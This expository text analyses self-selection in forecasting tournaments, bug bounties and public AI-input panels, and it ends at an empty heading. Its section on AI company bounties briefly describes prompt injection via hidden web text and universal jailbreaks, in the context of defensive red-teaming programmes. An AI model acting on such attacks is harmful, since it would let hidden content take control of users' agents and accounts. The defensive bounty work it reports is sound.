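In a forecasting tournament, an organiser posts questions about the future, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea will kill anyone in the coming year. Participants answer with a probability, which they can usually change as news comes in, and the organiser scores them once the outcome is clear. Many tournaments let participants choose which questions to answer, so researchers can study self-selection where answers can be checked against events.

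### How a forecast earns its score

Most tournaments use the Brier score, named after the author of a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If p is the stated probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = 2(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% earns 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always earns 0.5. (Some tournaments leave out the 2.)

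Suppose the event's true probability is q. A forecaster who says p can then expect, on average,

expected score = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when p equals q, so people do best by stating what they believe. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.02 for an event that is 99% certain.

Nobody ever learns q, but *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that a tournament can still measure people's relative ability if they all answer the same questions. The second term is then the same for everyone, so it cancels when the organiser subtracts one person's score from another's. If people answer different questions, the term doesn't cancel, and the difference in scores reflects both skill and choice of question.

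### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American government agency, ran a forecasting tournament between five research teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers online. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that 83% of them were men, 74% were American citizens and 57% had postgraduate training. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them together in teams.

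To enter, volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete two hours of psychological and political tests (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017, *An IRT forecasting model*). *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. An unrepresentative group is an advantage here, as it was with the programmers in the earlier example.

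Volunteers could choose their questions, and they answered an average of 55 a year. Over three years, more than 4,300 people made about 458,000 forecasts on over 300 questions, yet almost 66% of possible person-question pairs had no forecast. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes a $150 payment to forecasters who met a minimum level of participation, whatever their accuracy. The money did little to fill the gaps. Even among the hundred most active people, about 42% of forecasts were missing from a snapshot of 60 events.

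Bo and colleagues think it is safe to assume that people favoured subjects they knew and questions that looked easy. IARPA had tried to exclude the easiest questions by choosing ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. But within that range, the part of the expected score that no forecaster can avoid still ranges from 0.18 to 0.50.

### Why raw averages mislead

Suppose forecaster Y is better than forecaster X on both easy and hard questions, but answers more of the hard ones.

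| | Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | Easy questions answered | Hard questions answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 0.05 | 0.30 | 8 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster Y | 0.02 | 0.27 | 2 | 8 | 0.22 |

X's average is less than half of Y's, so X would rank far above Y on a leaderboard. If each had answered five questions of each kind, X would have averaged 0.175 and Y 0.145.

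The table contains enough information to correct the ranking. Both people score 0.25 worse on hard questions than on easy ones, so that gap is due to the difficulty of the questions. Y scores 0.03 better than X on both kinds of question, which reflects a difference in skill. This correction requires some overlap between the questions people answer. If X had answered only easy questions and Y only hard ones, and nobody else had answered both, it would be impossible to tell a difference in skill from a difference in difficulty. Bo and colleagues give the example of two financial analysts, one who covers carmakers and one who covers telephone companies.

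### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) extends this correction to large, incomplete tables. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had answered different questions. Its simplest form is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a person's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the scores of two chatbot answers. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the responses at once.

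Forecasts are probabilities, not right or wrong answers, so Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, had to adapt the method. They took the probability each person gave to the outcome that actually occurred, stretched it onto a scale without limits, and modelled it as

forecast = easiness of the question at that time + discrimination × ability + error

A question's easiness can change as its deadline approaches. An election, for example, is easier to forecast the night before than in the spring. A question's discrimination is how well it separates good forecasters from bad ones. A question whose outcome is a complete surprise has little discrimination, since almost everyone gets it wrong.

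The data came from the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,593 people answered 199 questions. The researchers used only the 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-option questions. They hid 30% of the forecasts and tried to predict them from the rest. A model based only on the question explained about 15% of the variation, one based only on the forecaster's identity explained about 5%, and the full model explained 43%. Even among these committed forecasters, the question predicted a forecast better than the forecaster's identity did, which is why raw averages are so easily distorted.

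The model also gave more consistent estimates from little data. Its estimates of people's ability from ten forecasts had a correlation of 0.73 with its estimates from 66 others, compared with 0.48 for average Brier scores. But this test compared each measure with itself, and a measure can be consistent without predicting accuracy.

Bo and colleagues ran a harder test, using three years of data to predict 130 people's Brier scores in the fourth year. People's raw average Brier scores from the first three years explained 37% of the variation, while estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model explained only 7%. That model rates bold forecasters more highly and penalises confident mistakes much less than the Brier score does. Bo and colleagues' model, which builds in the Brier score, explained 39%. Its small improvement over the raw averages is unsurprising, because these people had answered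 almost every question, so there was little self-selection to correct.

To test larger gaps, Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters whose true expertise they knew. With complete data, the correlation between estimated and true expertise was 0.97. With 80% of the forecasts missing, it was 0.88 if the gaps were random and 0.85 if they depended on the forecaster's expertise. That is reassuring, but a harder case is a forecaster who is mediocre overall and answers only the few questions on which they have inside knowledge. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), which uses similar models on incomplete test results, warns that such non-random gaps may still bias the estimates.

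### What skipping reveals

In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) used people's choice of questions as evidence of their ability, rather than treating it only as a nuisance. They extended an item-response model to include these choices and compared it with a simpler model. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and including the choices gave better estimates of ability than forecasts alone did.

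Suppose, for example, that half of all forecasters are good and answer 60% of questions, while the rest answer 40%. If someone answers seven questions out of ten, and each decision is independent, the odds that this person is good are (0.6 / 0.4)⁷ × (0.4 / 0.6)³, or about 5 to 1, before any question has resolved. In their earlier paper, Merkle and colleagues suggested a more general version, in which each person has a second trait, "response propensity", that predicts whether they answer and can also be related to how well they forecast.

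Evidence is mixed on whether good forecasters answer more questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites an analysis of Good Judgment Project data in which people who answered more questions were slightly less accurate, after adjusting for difficulty. The correlation was 0.07, which explains about half a percent of the variation in accuracy. The two studies measured skill differently, and it would be unwise to rely on a count of answers in a new tournament without checking whether it tracks skill there.

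The kind of question people skip may reveal more. For *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, Bennett (2020) mixed six questions with no correct answer into a quiz of 94 general-knowledge questions and let people skip any of them. Skipping the impossible questions was a better predictor of how much a person would add to the crowd's accuracy than the person's own accuracy was. People who know what they don't know help a crowd by not adding bad guesses. In a related experiment, *Making a Wiser Crowd* found that groups whose members chose their questions were more accurate than groups whose members were assigned questions.

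However, people who choose freely tend to choose the same questions, which leaves other questions with few answers. In a later government tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Bennett's team let its forecasters choose freely for seven weeks. After that, anyone starting a new question had to pick from the ten least popular.

Researchers also have to decide how to score people who rarely take part. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) gives forecasters a value of zero for a season they missed and pulls the values of occasional participants towards zero, so that two or three lucky forecasts aren't mistaken for skill. This is sensible when there is little data, but it ignores what low activity might itself reveal about a forecaster, which Merkle and colleagues take into account.

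### Scoring rules that change the choice

The Good Judgment Project told volunteers to minimise their average Brier score over the questions they chose. Under that rule, a forecaster with an average of 0.10 should skip any question on which they expect to score above 0.10. Even someone who knew every true probability could expect to score 0.10 or lower only on questions whose outcome was at least about 95% certain.

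A tournament can remove this incentive by giving people who skip a question the group's median score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, does something equivalent. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) explains that the site subtracts the median forecaster's score from each person's score every day and counts a day without a forecast as zero. Someone who expects to score 0.30 on a hard question when the median is 0.40 can now expect to improve their result by 0.10 by answering. People gain by answering questions on which they expect to beat the median, but they still gain by skipping those on which they expect to do worse.

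The rule also affects when people answer. Someone who is equally wrong on both days of a two-day question receives twice the penalty of someone who answers only on the second day and is just as wrong, although the early forecaster had less information. Schuler and colleagues propose giving the worst possible score, 2, for every day without a forecast. Since a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, even a person who knows nothing about a question should then answer it. That would fill the gaps in the table, partly with uninformed guesses, and the organiser could no longer learn much from who didn't answer.

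### Invited panels

An organiser can also invite particular people and ask them all the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute does this when it asks panels of AI experts and superforecasters about the future of AI. Self-selection then happens only when people decide whether to accept the invitation and whether to finish.

Suppose half of the invited experts expect a certain AI milestone by 2040. Of these, 40% accept the invitation, and 90% of those who accept finish the survey. For the other half, the rates are 20% and 60%. Three quarters of the people who finish will then be people who expect the milestone by 2040. A reader can't detect this bias from the panel's median forecast. Even knowing how many people were invited, accepted and finished, a reader could only work out how large the bias might be. To measure it, the organiser would need to get forecasts from some of those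 who refused, perhaps by asking them a single question.

Open tournaments also lose people before they make a forecast. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 1,939 volunteers assigned to one team completed its entry tests, which took 51 minutes on average. Only 559 of them made a forecast, and 326 made at least five. As with the slogans on LabintheWild, age and gender barely predicted who would take part. Those who made a forecast and those who never did were both about 43 years old on average, and women made up 19% of one group and 16% of the other.

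Superforecasters have a measured track record, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year. Kokotajlo points out that this is not direct evidence of how well they forecast longer-range questions about AI. A forecast for 2040 may take decades to score, so for now the organiser of a panel has to decide how far to trust each group without knowing which is right.

### Weights for forecasters and for raters

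Once questions resolve, organisers can give more weight to people with better records, but this only helps if skill lasts. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which suggests that it does, although people who always chose easy questions could also stay near the top. Bo and colleagues' results make that explanation less likely. Superforecasters stood out from other forecasters even more clearly when the model accounted for differences between questions than they did on raw Brier scores.

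Developers could do the same with raters on tasks that have a right answer, such as spotting which of two programs is faulty, but not on questions of value. A rater who skips a comparison about abortion may have no opinion, find the subject painful, or want a quicker item. Forecasters skip questions for equally varied reasons, but researchers can eventually check against outcomes whether those who skip are less accurate. No later event will show what the rater would have preferred, or that the preference was wrong.

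When outcomes are years away, forecasting researchers use agreement with the group as a substitute for accuracy, scoring people on how close they are to the crowd's average forecast. In a study of 175 forecasters that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, these scores correlated at 0.44 with accuracy on a separate set of questions. The method works because a crowd is usually closer to the truth than most of its members, which researchers know only because they have checked crowds' forecasts against outcomes.

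Applied to values, the same method would worsen the bias from self-selection. In the earlier political example, 68.3% of participants preferred answer 1, although only 45% of the population did. If the developer halved the weight of everyone who disagreed with the majority, 90% of the participants from group B and 20% of those from group A would lose half their weight, and answer 1's share would rise to 81%.

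## Bug bounties: how scope and reward decide who looks for faults

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites outsiders to attack its software and pays for the flaws they report. Paying by results is practical because the organisation can usually confirm a flaw as soon as someone shows how to exploit it. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started the first such programme in 1995. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that internal security teams are small and know a limited range of techniques. Attackers collectively know many, and a bounty can bring a similar variety of people to the defence.

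Each programme publishes its scope, meaning the products that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw that count. It also publishes its rewards, which are higher for more serious flaws, and normally pays only the first person to report each flaw. Participants, who call themselves hunters, can choose among thousands of programmes on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

### Who works for a chance of payment

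Someone who searches for a week and finds nothing, or reports a flaw a day after somebody else, earns nothing. In 2015 HackerOne received about 1,500 reports on its own software from nearly 600 hunters. It fixed 58 valid flaws and paid 41 people, or about one participant in fifteen. The top rewards can be a poor guide to what people earn. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a security company's programme that offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows protection software. About 420 people took part in 2025 and shared $59,400, an average of about $140.

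Even the best hunters often earn little. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reviews a study of 61 HackerOne programmes and one at Facebook, in which the top six HackerOne earners averaged $16,544 a year. It concludes that bounties mainly suit students who want to learn and people in poorer countries, where dollars go further. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) supports the point about poorer countries. Its analysis of 124,172 HackerOne reports from 2014 to 2021 found that hunters' locations resembled those of online gig workers more closely than those of software developers.

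Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. Of these, 147 were men and two were women, 124 were under 30, and 64 lived in South Asia, compared with 22 in North America. The researchers recruited most of them by writing to people who had recently published a bug report, so the survey largely misses those who tried hunting and gave up.

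The hunters also rated 15 considerations in choosing a programme. The researchers turned the ratings into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use for chatbot answers. Scope scored highest at 0.156, followed by the expected reward at 0.120. The chance that a hunter ranks scope above reward is only 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.120), or 57%. The price list and familiarity with the technology scored just below the reward.

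The company's industry scored only 0.021, so hunters seem to care little whether a programme belongs to a hospital or a shop. They care a lot about whether it covers a website or an iPhone app, because most of them know one technology better than another. Scope can therefore select hunters by topic even when they have no interest in the company's business.

In interviews, most hunters preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. Three who specialised in serious flaws cared about the largest rewards, while three others looked at the rewards for minor and moderate flaws because they thought they couldn't find a critical one. A company that raises only its top reward may attract specialists without giving other hunters a reason to join. One hunter looked for programmes that paid nothing because flaws were easier to find there.

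### Letting hunters choose the target

*An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu) compared two platforms with opposite rules on scope, using data up to July 2015. On HackerOne, organisations joined voluntarily and decided what hunters could test. On the Chinese platform Wooyun, hunters could report a flaw in almost any website, whether or not its owner had asked for reports.

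| | HackerOne | Wooyun |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | Organisations | Hunters |
| Hunters | 1,653 | 7,744 |
| Reports | 10,997 | 64,134 |
| Organisations covered | 99 | 17,328 |

All 99 organisations on HackerOne were technology companies, so hunters who were good at finding flaws in university websites could not use the platform to report them to a university. Wooyun's reports covered 3,179 government bodies, 1,457 educational institutions and 1,040 financial ones. Wooyun was also older and served a different country, so its rule on scope may not explain the whole difference.

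The wider coverage also created a risk, because Wooyun published the details of each flaw after 45 days and many smaller organisations weren't ready to respond. Grossklags told a conference of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that organisations left about a quarter of the reports unhandled (FTC transcript, 2016). Those flaws could become public while attackers could still use them.

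On HackerOne, each extra $100 in a programme's average bounty was associated with about three more reports a month, after adjusting for the website's popularity and the number of hunters on the platform. Yet the third of programmes that paid nothing received a fifth of all reports, about half as many per programme as the paying ones. Some of the hunters who reported to unpaid programmes may have wanted practice, recognition or less competition, the last of which was a motive for one hunter Akgul and colleagues interviewed.

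### The prolific few and everyone else

An earlier study of Wooyun, *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014), covered 16,446 reports by 3,254 hunters. Peters (2015) gives its main figures in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*. The 191 most active hunters, 6% of the total, averaged 43 reports each and submitted about half of all the reports. The other 3,063 averaged three each.

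The prolific hunters mostly looked for two common flaws, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database or a web page. Their finds were slightly more serious on average, but the occasional hunters found more of the unusual flaws, such as errors in a website's logic that let someone skip a step. A company that invited only the most productive 6% would lose half of the reports and much of the variety.

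The study that Trail of Bits reviews recommends invitation-only programmes, prices that rise with each valid report from the same person, and grants for talented hunters even when they find nothing. In its data, the 7% of participants with ten or more paid reports earned 1,622 bounties, and everyone else earned 2,523. One reason for the recommendations is the work of reading bad reports, since only 4% to 5% of reports sent to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Trail of Bits, which sells consulting, prefers hiring consultants. It objects that invitation-only programmes keep newcomers from building the record they need to be invited.

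### Why hunters leave for new programmes

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied records of 35 public HackerOne programmes and reached nearly the opposite recommendation. They argue that a hunter working on one programme first finds the flaws that suit their skills. Once few of those remain, each further flaw is harder to find, because learning a new way of thinking is slow.

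Suppose that each success multiplies the chance of another by β, a number below one. If β is 0.7, the chance after five successes is 0.7⁵, or 17% of what it was at the start. A hunter weighs this chance against the reward:

expected payoff = chance of finding the flaw × reward

To keep the payoff constant, the company would have to make each reward about 43% larger than the last (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43), which no company could do for long.

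The researchers then measured how quickly chances fell and rewards rose. Within a single programme, the frequency with which hunters reached their k-th flaw fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while their cumulative reward grew in proportion to k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives k^−0.45, so the payoff at the tenth flaw was about 35% of the payoff at the first. For hunters working across all the programmes, the exponents were −1.05 and 1.24, which gives k^0.19. By this measure, the payoff at the tenth flaw was about 55% higher than at the first. Hunters therefore earn more by taking the easy finds in one programme and moving to the next.

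The calculation leaves out the effort of searching, for which the researchers had no good data. It also doesn't distinguish hunters who stopped reporting because they ran out of ideas from those who got bored or found a job. Still, hunters did move as the argument predicts. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Programmes also received fewer reports as they aged, with one ten times as old as another typically receiving them at about 40% of the rate.

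When a new programme launched, older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones did, perhaps because the hunters most inclined to move had already left. When Akgul and colleagues asked hunters directly, a programme's age was near the bottom of the list, at 0.023. The two findings are compatible if hunters care about the chance of finding something and a new programme offers a better one. A questionnaire can also miss what behaviour shows, as in the experiment with invitations about gun control.

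Because hunters move between programmes, a decline in reports is hard to interpret. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found that reports were declining in 32 of the 49 HackerOne programmes with enough data, and took this as a sign of better security. Grossklags added that some early reports were probably flaws hunters had saved up until someone would pay for them. Both explanations are plausible, but reports would also decline if hunters had left for other programmes and the software were no more secure.

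Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to spend more on recruiting new hunters than on keeping successful ones. Programmes with twice as many hunters had 2.14 times as many flaws reported, though weak software may also attract more hunters. The researchers also suggest advertising major updates, which give people new code to search. The Wooyun figures support them on variety. The main argument for a small elite is the cost of sorting reports, which AI has since raised.

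### What AI companies pay for

Bounties on AI systems pay for some, but not all, new kinds of fault. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, concentrates on agents, meaning AI systems that browse, write code or act on a user's accounts. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $7,500 for a serious flaw that hunters can reproduce consistently. For example, hidden text on a web page might take control of a user's agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

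OpenAI excludes most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) that produce only rude language or information that a search engine would find. This saves the company from paying for thousands of trivial reports but, together with the 50% threshold, favours people who think like security engineers. A chatbot that gives dangerous financial advice once in every 50 conversations could harm many people, but a hunter would have to argue for an exception to be paid. Advice was the largest category among the conversations that real users flagged in Weidinger and colleagues' comparison, and these rules give hunters little reason to look for faults in it.

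OpenAI runs a separate programme, with much larger rewards, for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. In 2026 it turned a bounty on GPT-5.5 into a continuing private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, a hunter must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer a whole set of the company's test questions.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Its main bounty on HackerOne covers infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by its models are out of scope, and people can report them by email instead. In May 2026 Anthropic closed a separate channel for security reports and directed everyone to the HackerOne bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Its bounties for universal jailbreaks require an invitation. When Anthropic announced the first, it said it planned to open it more widely later. The successor, which began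 in May 2025, was still invitation-only, although people could apply through Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Vetting makes sense here, as it does for the invited red-teamers described earlier, because a successful hunter may end up with dangerous information. But under these rules, the public can earn money for finding weaknesses in software, while a small approved group searches for the models' worst failures.

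### Prizes for finding bias

Neither company's price list offers much for finding that a model treats one group worse than another. Twitter tried paying for such findings in 2021, after users complained that its program for cropping photographs favoured white faces. It released the program and held a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500 by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the program favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned ones. The start-up HALT AI came second with evidence of bias against people with white or grey hair. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, came third by showing that the program favoured English text over Arabic.

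The three winners looked for different things, and the third had to think of testing Arabic. If only experts on face recognition had been allowed to enter, they would probably have missed the third winner's finding.

Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the 2023 red-teaming event in Las Vegas, later ran its own bias bounties. One asked entrants to build a model that recognises extremist propaganda in images, a task that rewards people who can train a model. In Twitter's contest, an entrant could succeed by knowing whom the program might fail, provided they had enough technical skill to test the idea.

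### Nine invitations and no acceptances

Organisers can also misjudge what will attract people. In March 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, held a contest in which AI agents and human teams tried to solve 20 hacking puzzles in 48 hours. It offered $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) provides a rare record of who was invited and who took part.

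| | Invited | Accepted | Came uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that build hacking AI | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI companies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov expected the start-ups to welcome the publicity of beating human teams, but most did not reply. The researchers suspect that these companies already had customers, or could prove themselves by ranking highly in established bug bounties. Companies with more to lose from a bad result may also have stayed away, but the table can't show this.

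CAI, the start-up that entered uninvited, finished ahead of every other AI team. It had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, while one individual spent 17 hours on another agent. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. An invitation-only contest would have excluded both, but the best score would still have been 19, because Palisade's own best agent and FCT, the team from the leading AI company that accepted its invitation, also solved 19.

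A week later, Palisade invited the same AI teams to a much larger contest. Only CAI entered, alongside Palisade's own team. About two thirds of the new puzzles required agents to interact with other computers, which Palisade's agents were not designed to do. CAI solved 20 out of 62. The best score in such a contest is a minimum estimate of what AI can do, because a stronger team may not have entered.

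### When writing a report costs almost nothing

By 2026 AI tools had changed who sends reports as well as what hunters look for. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and takes five hours to write, and the hunter values an hour at $10. The hunter should write one only if its chance of success is above 10%. If an AI tool cuts the work to five minutes, a chance of 0.2% is enough. Someone who can't tell a real flaw from an imaginary one then has a reason to send hundreds of reports, and the company still has to check each one.

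Submissions to the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The programmer Daniel Stenberg had already ended payments for reports of flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He wanted to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. The project once received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to Computer Weekly. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April. The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the disruption under the title *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

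HackerOne's figures are less gloomy. According to AI Directory's *AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*, its submissions rose by 76% in the year to March, while the share that were valid stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, there were now 176, with real flaws rising from about 25 to 44 and false alarms from about 75 to 132. A large company with staff to sort the reports may be better off, but a volunteer project like curl has to find time for the 57 or so extra false alarms.

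The new senders include beginners trying bug hunting, experienced hunters misled by their AI agents, and people running systems that search and report automatically. Companies have responded with background checks and automatic filters. These may stop careless beginners, but they also make it harder for capable newcomers to get started, which is the problem Trail of Bits saw in invitation-only programmes. Ending payment is a blunter remedy that removes the reason to send a bad report in the hope of a reward, and the earlier HackerOne data suggest that some hunters will still take part.

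### Why duplicates matter less than votes

As in red-teaming, one able hunter is enough to find a flaw, so an unrepresentative group of hunters leaves gaps in coverage but doesn't skew an average. If 100 hunters report the same flaw, the company fixes it and rejects 99 duplicates, which waste time but don't conceal other flaws. By contrast, when 100 raters with the same taste judge the same pair of answers, each adds a vote that pulls the average toward that taste.

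Suppose 1,000 hunters know websites and 20 know phone apps, and each of the 20 has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw in an app. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 64%. Recruiting 40 more app specialists raises it to 95%, without removing any website hunters. In the political example with groups A and B, 68.3% of participants preferred answer 1, although only 45% of the population did. Adding 40 people from the under-represented group lowers the figure only to 66.5%. The developer would have to recruit far more of them or give the majority's answers less weight.

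This advantage shrinks when people disagree about what counts as a flaw, because a panel of judges can be as unrepresentative as a panel of raters. Duplicate reports can also regain influence if a developer trains a safety filter on every one it receives. A hundred versions of one popular trick would outweigh a single example of a rare one, unless the developer first grouped the similar reports.

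## Panels recruited to give public input on AI behaviour

Voting sites and bug bounties depend on whoever turns up. An organiser can instead choose which people it wants to hear from and invite them, though they can still decline. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this to get public input on how their models should behave. Governments do something similar when they select ordinary people to advise on policy.

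### Principles from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model compares answers using a list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the original list. In 2023, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to create one from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

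A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screening had produced more junk submissions, and explaining the subject to participants had not solved the problem.

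The panel matched the country on four traits, but its screen left out people who pay little attention to AI, and quotas for age or income could not correct for that. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required people to have recently read about AI and talked about it, which is a much stricter condition.

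Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries. Participants therefore set most of the agenda, but the researchers decided what was relevant. For example, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so.

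People had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 each on average, so a few enthusiasts probably did not dominate the voting as they did on Chatbot Arena.

To choose the final principles, the researchers used software that grouped people by how they had voted. It found two groups, with about 65% and 35% of the voters. Each statement then received a score:

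group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 79% of all voters agree with it, but its score, the product of the two groups' shares, is only 0.475. The cut-off was about 0.72, which gave the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. Since the product can't be larger than either share, a statement needed the support of at least about 72% of each group.

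*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, points out that this is still a kind of majority rule. A small group can block a principle but can't get one adopted if most other people dislike it. The score also protects only groups that appear among the voters, so it doesn't protect the people the screen excluded.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The models performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, this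 model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

On political survey questions, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so a model can follow a panel's wishes without sharing its opinions. The lower similarity is therefore not necessarily a failure.

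The experiment compared the public's principles with a developer's, so it can't show how much the choice of participants mattered. To find out, the researchers would need to recruit another panel without the screen and train a model on its principles. They also chose not to compare demographic groups, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid suggesting that participants spoke for their groups.

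### Prompts selected by OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their preferences with the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language.

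Unlike Anthropic's panel, which had proposed rules, OpenAI's participants judged examples. Each person saw between 5 and 20 invented requests, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. *CoVal*, a follow-up study by OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), reports that the requests covered twelve principles in the Model Spec on which people might reasonably differ, such as showing empathy and refusing to write erotica. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and another came from a manager who wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women.

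OpenAI selected the requests, which kept participants from concentrating on their favourite subjects but also prevented them from raising any that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI also had a model write answers from different points of view, which avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues found with PRISM, whose answers were too alike.

An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure therefore depends on how many requests were about these subjects. Suppose people agree with the Model Spec 60% of the time on these subjects and 90% of the time on everything else. Overall agreement is then 80% if a third of the requests are about these subjects, and 70% if two thirds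 are.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists new wording on political content among the adopted changes. According to the summary site LLMBase, the company did not adopt participants' preferences for allowing tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI worried that permissive rules could make mass manipulation easier, and noted that participants had judged erotica without having to consider children's safety.

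These concerns are reasonable, but they show how little power the panel had. OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to change. It did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. A more representative panel would have given better advice, but OpenAI could still have ignored it.

Minority views can also disappear when researchers summarise a panel's answers. Hitzig and colleagues condensed the criteria for each request into a list of up to four, choosing highly rated ones that did not conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, but the condensed list left this out. The researchers acknowledge that these lists often reflect the dominant views in the group.

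The researchers then tested the criteria on 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. In both groups, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore applied beyond the people who wrote them. But the newcomers had also chosen to join a study of AI, so the test gives little evidence about people who would have refused.

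### Drawing a panel by lot

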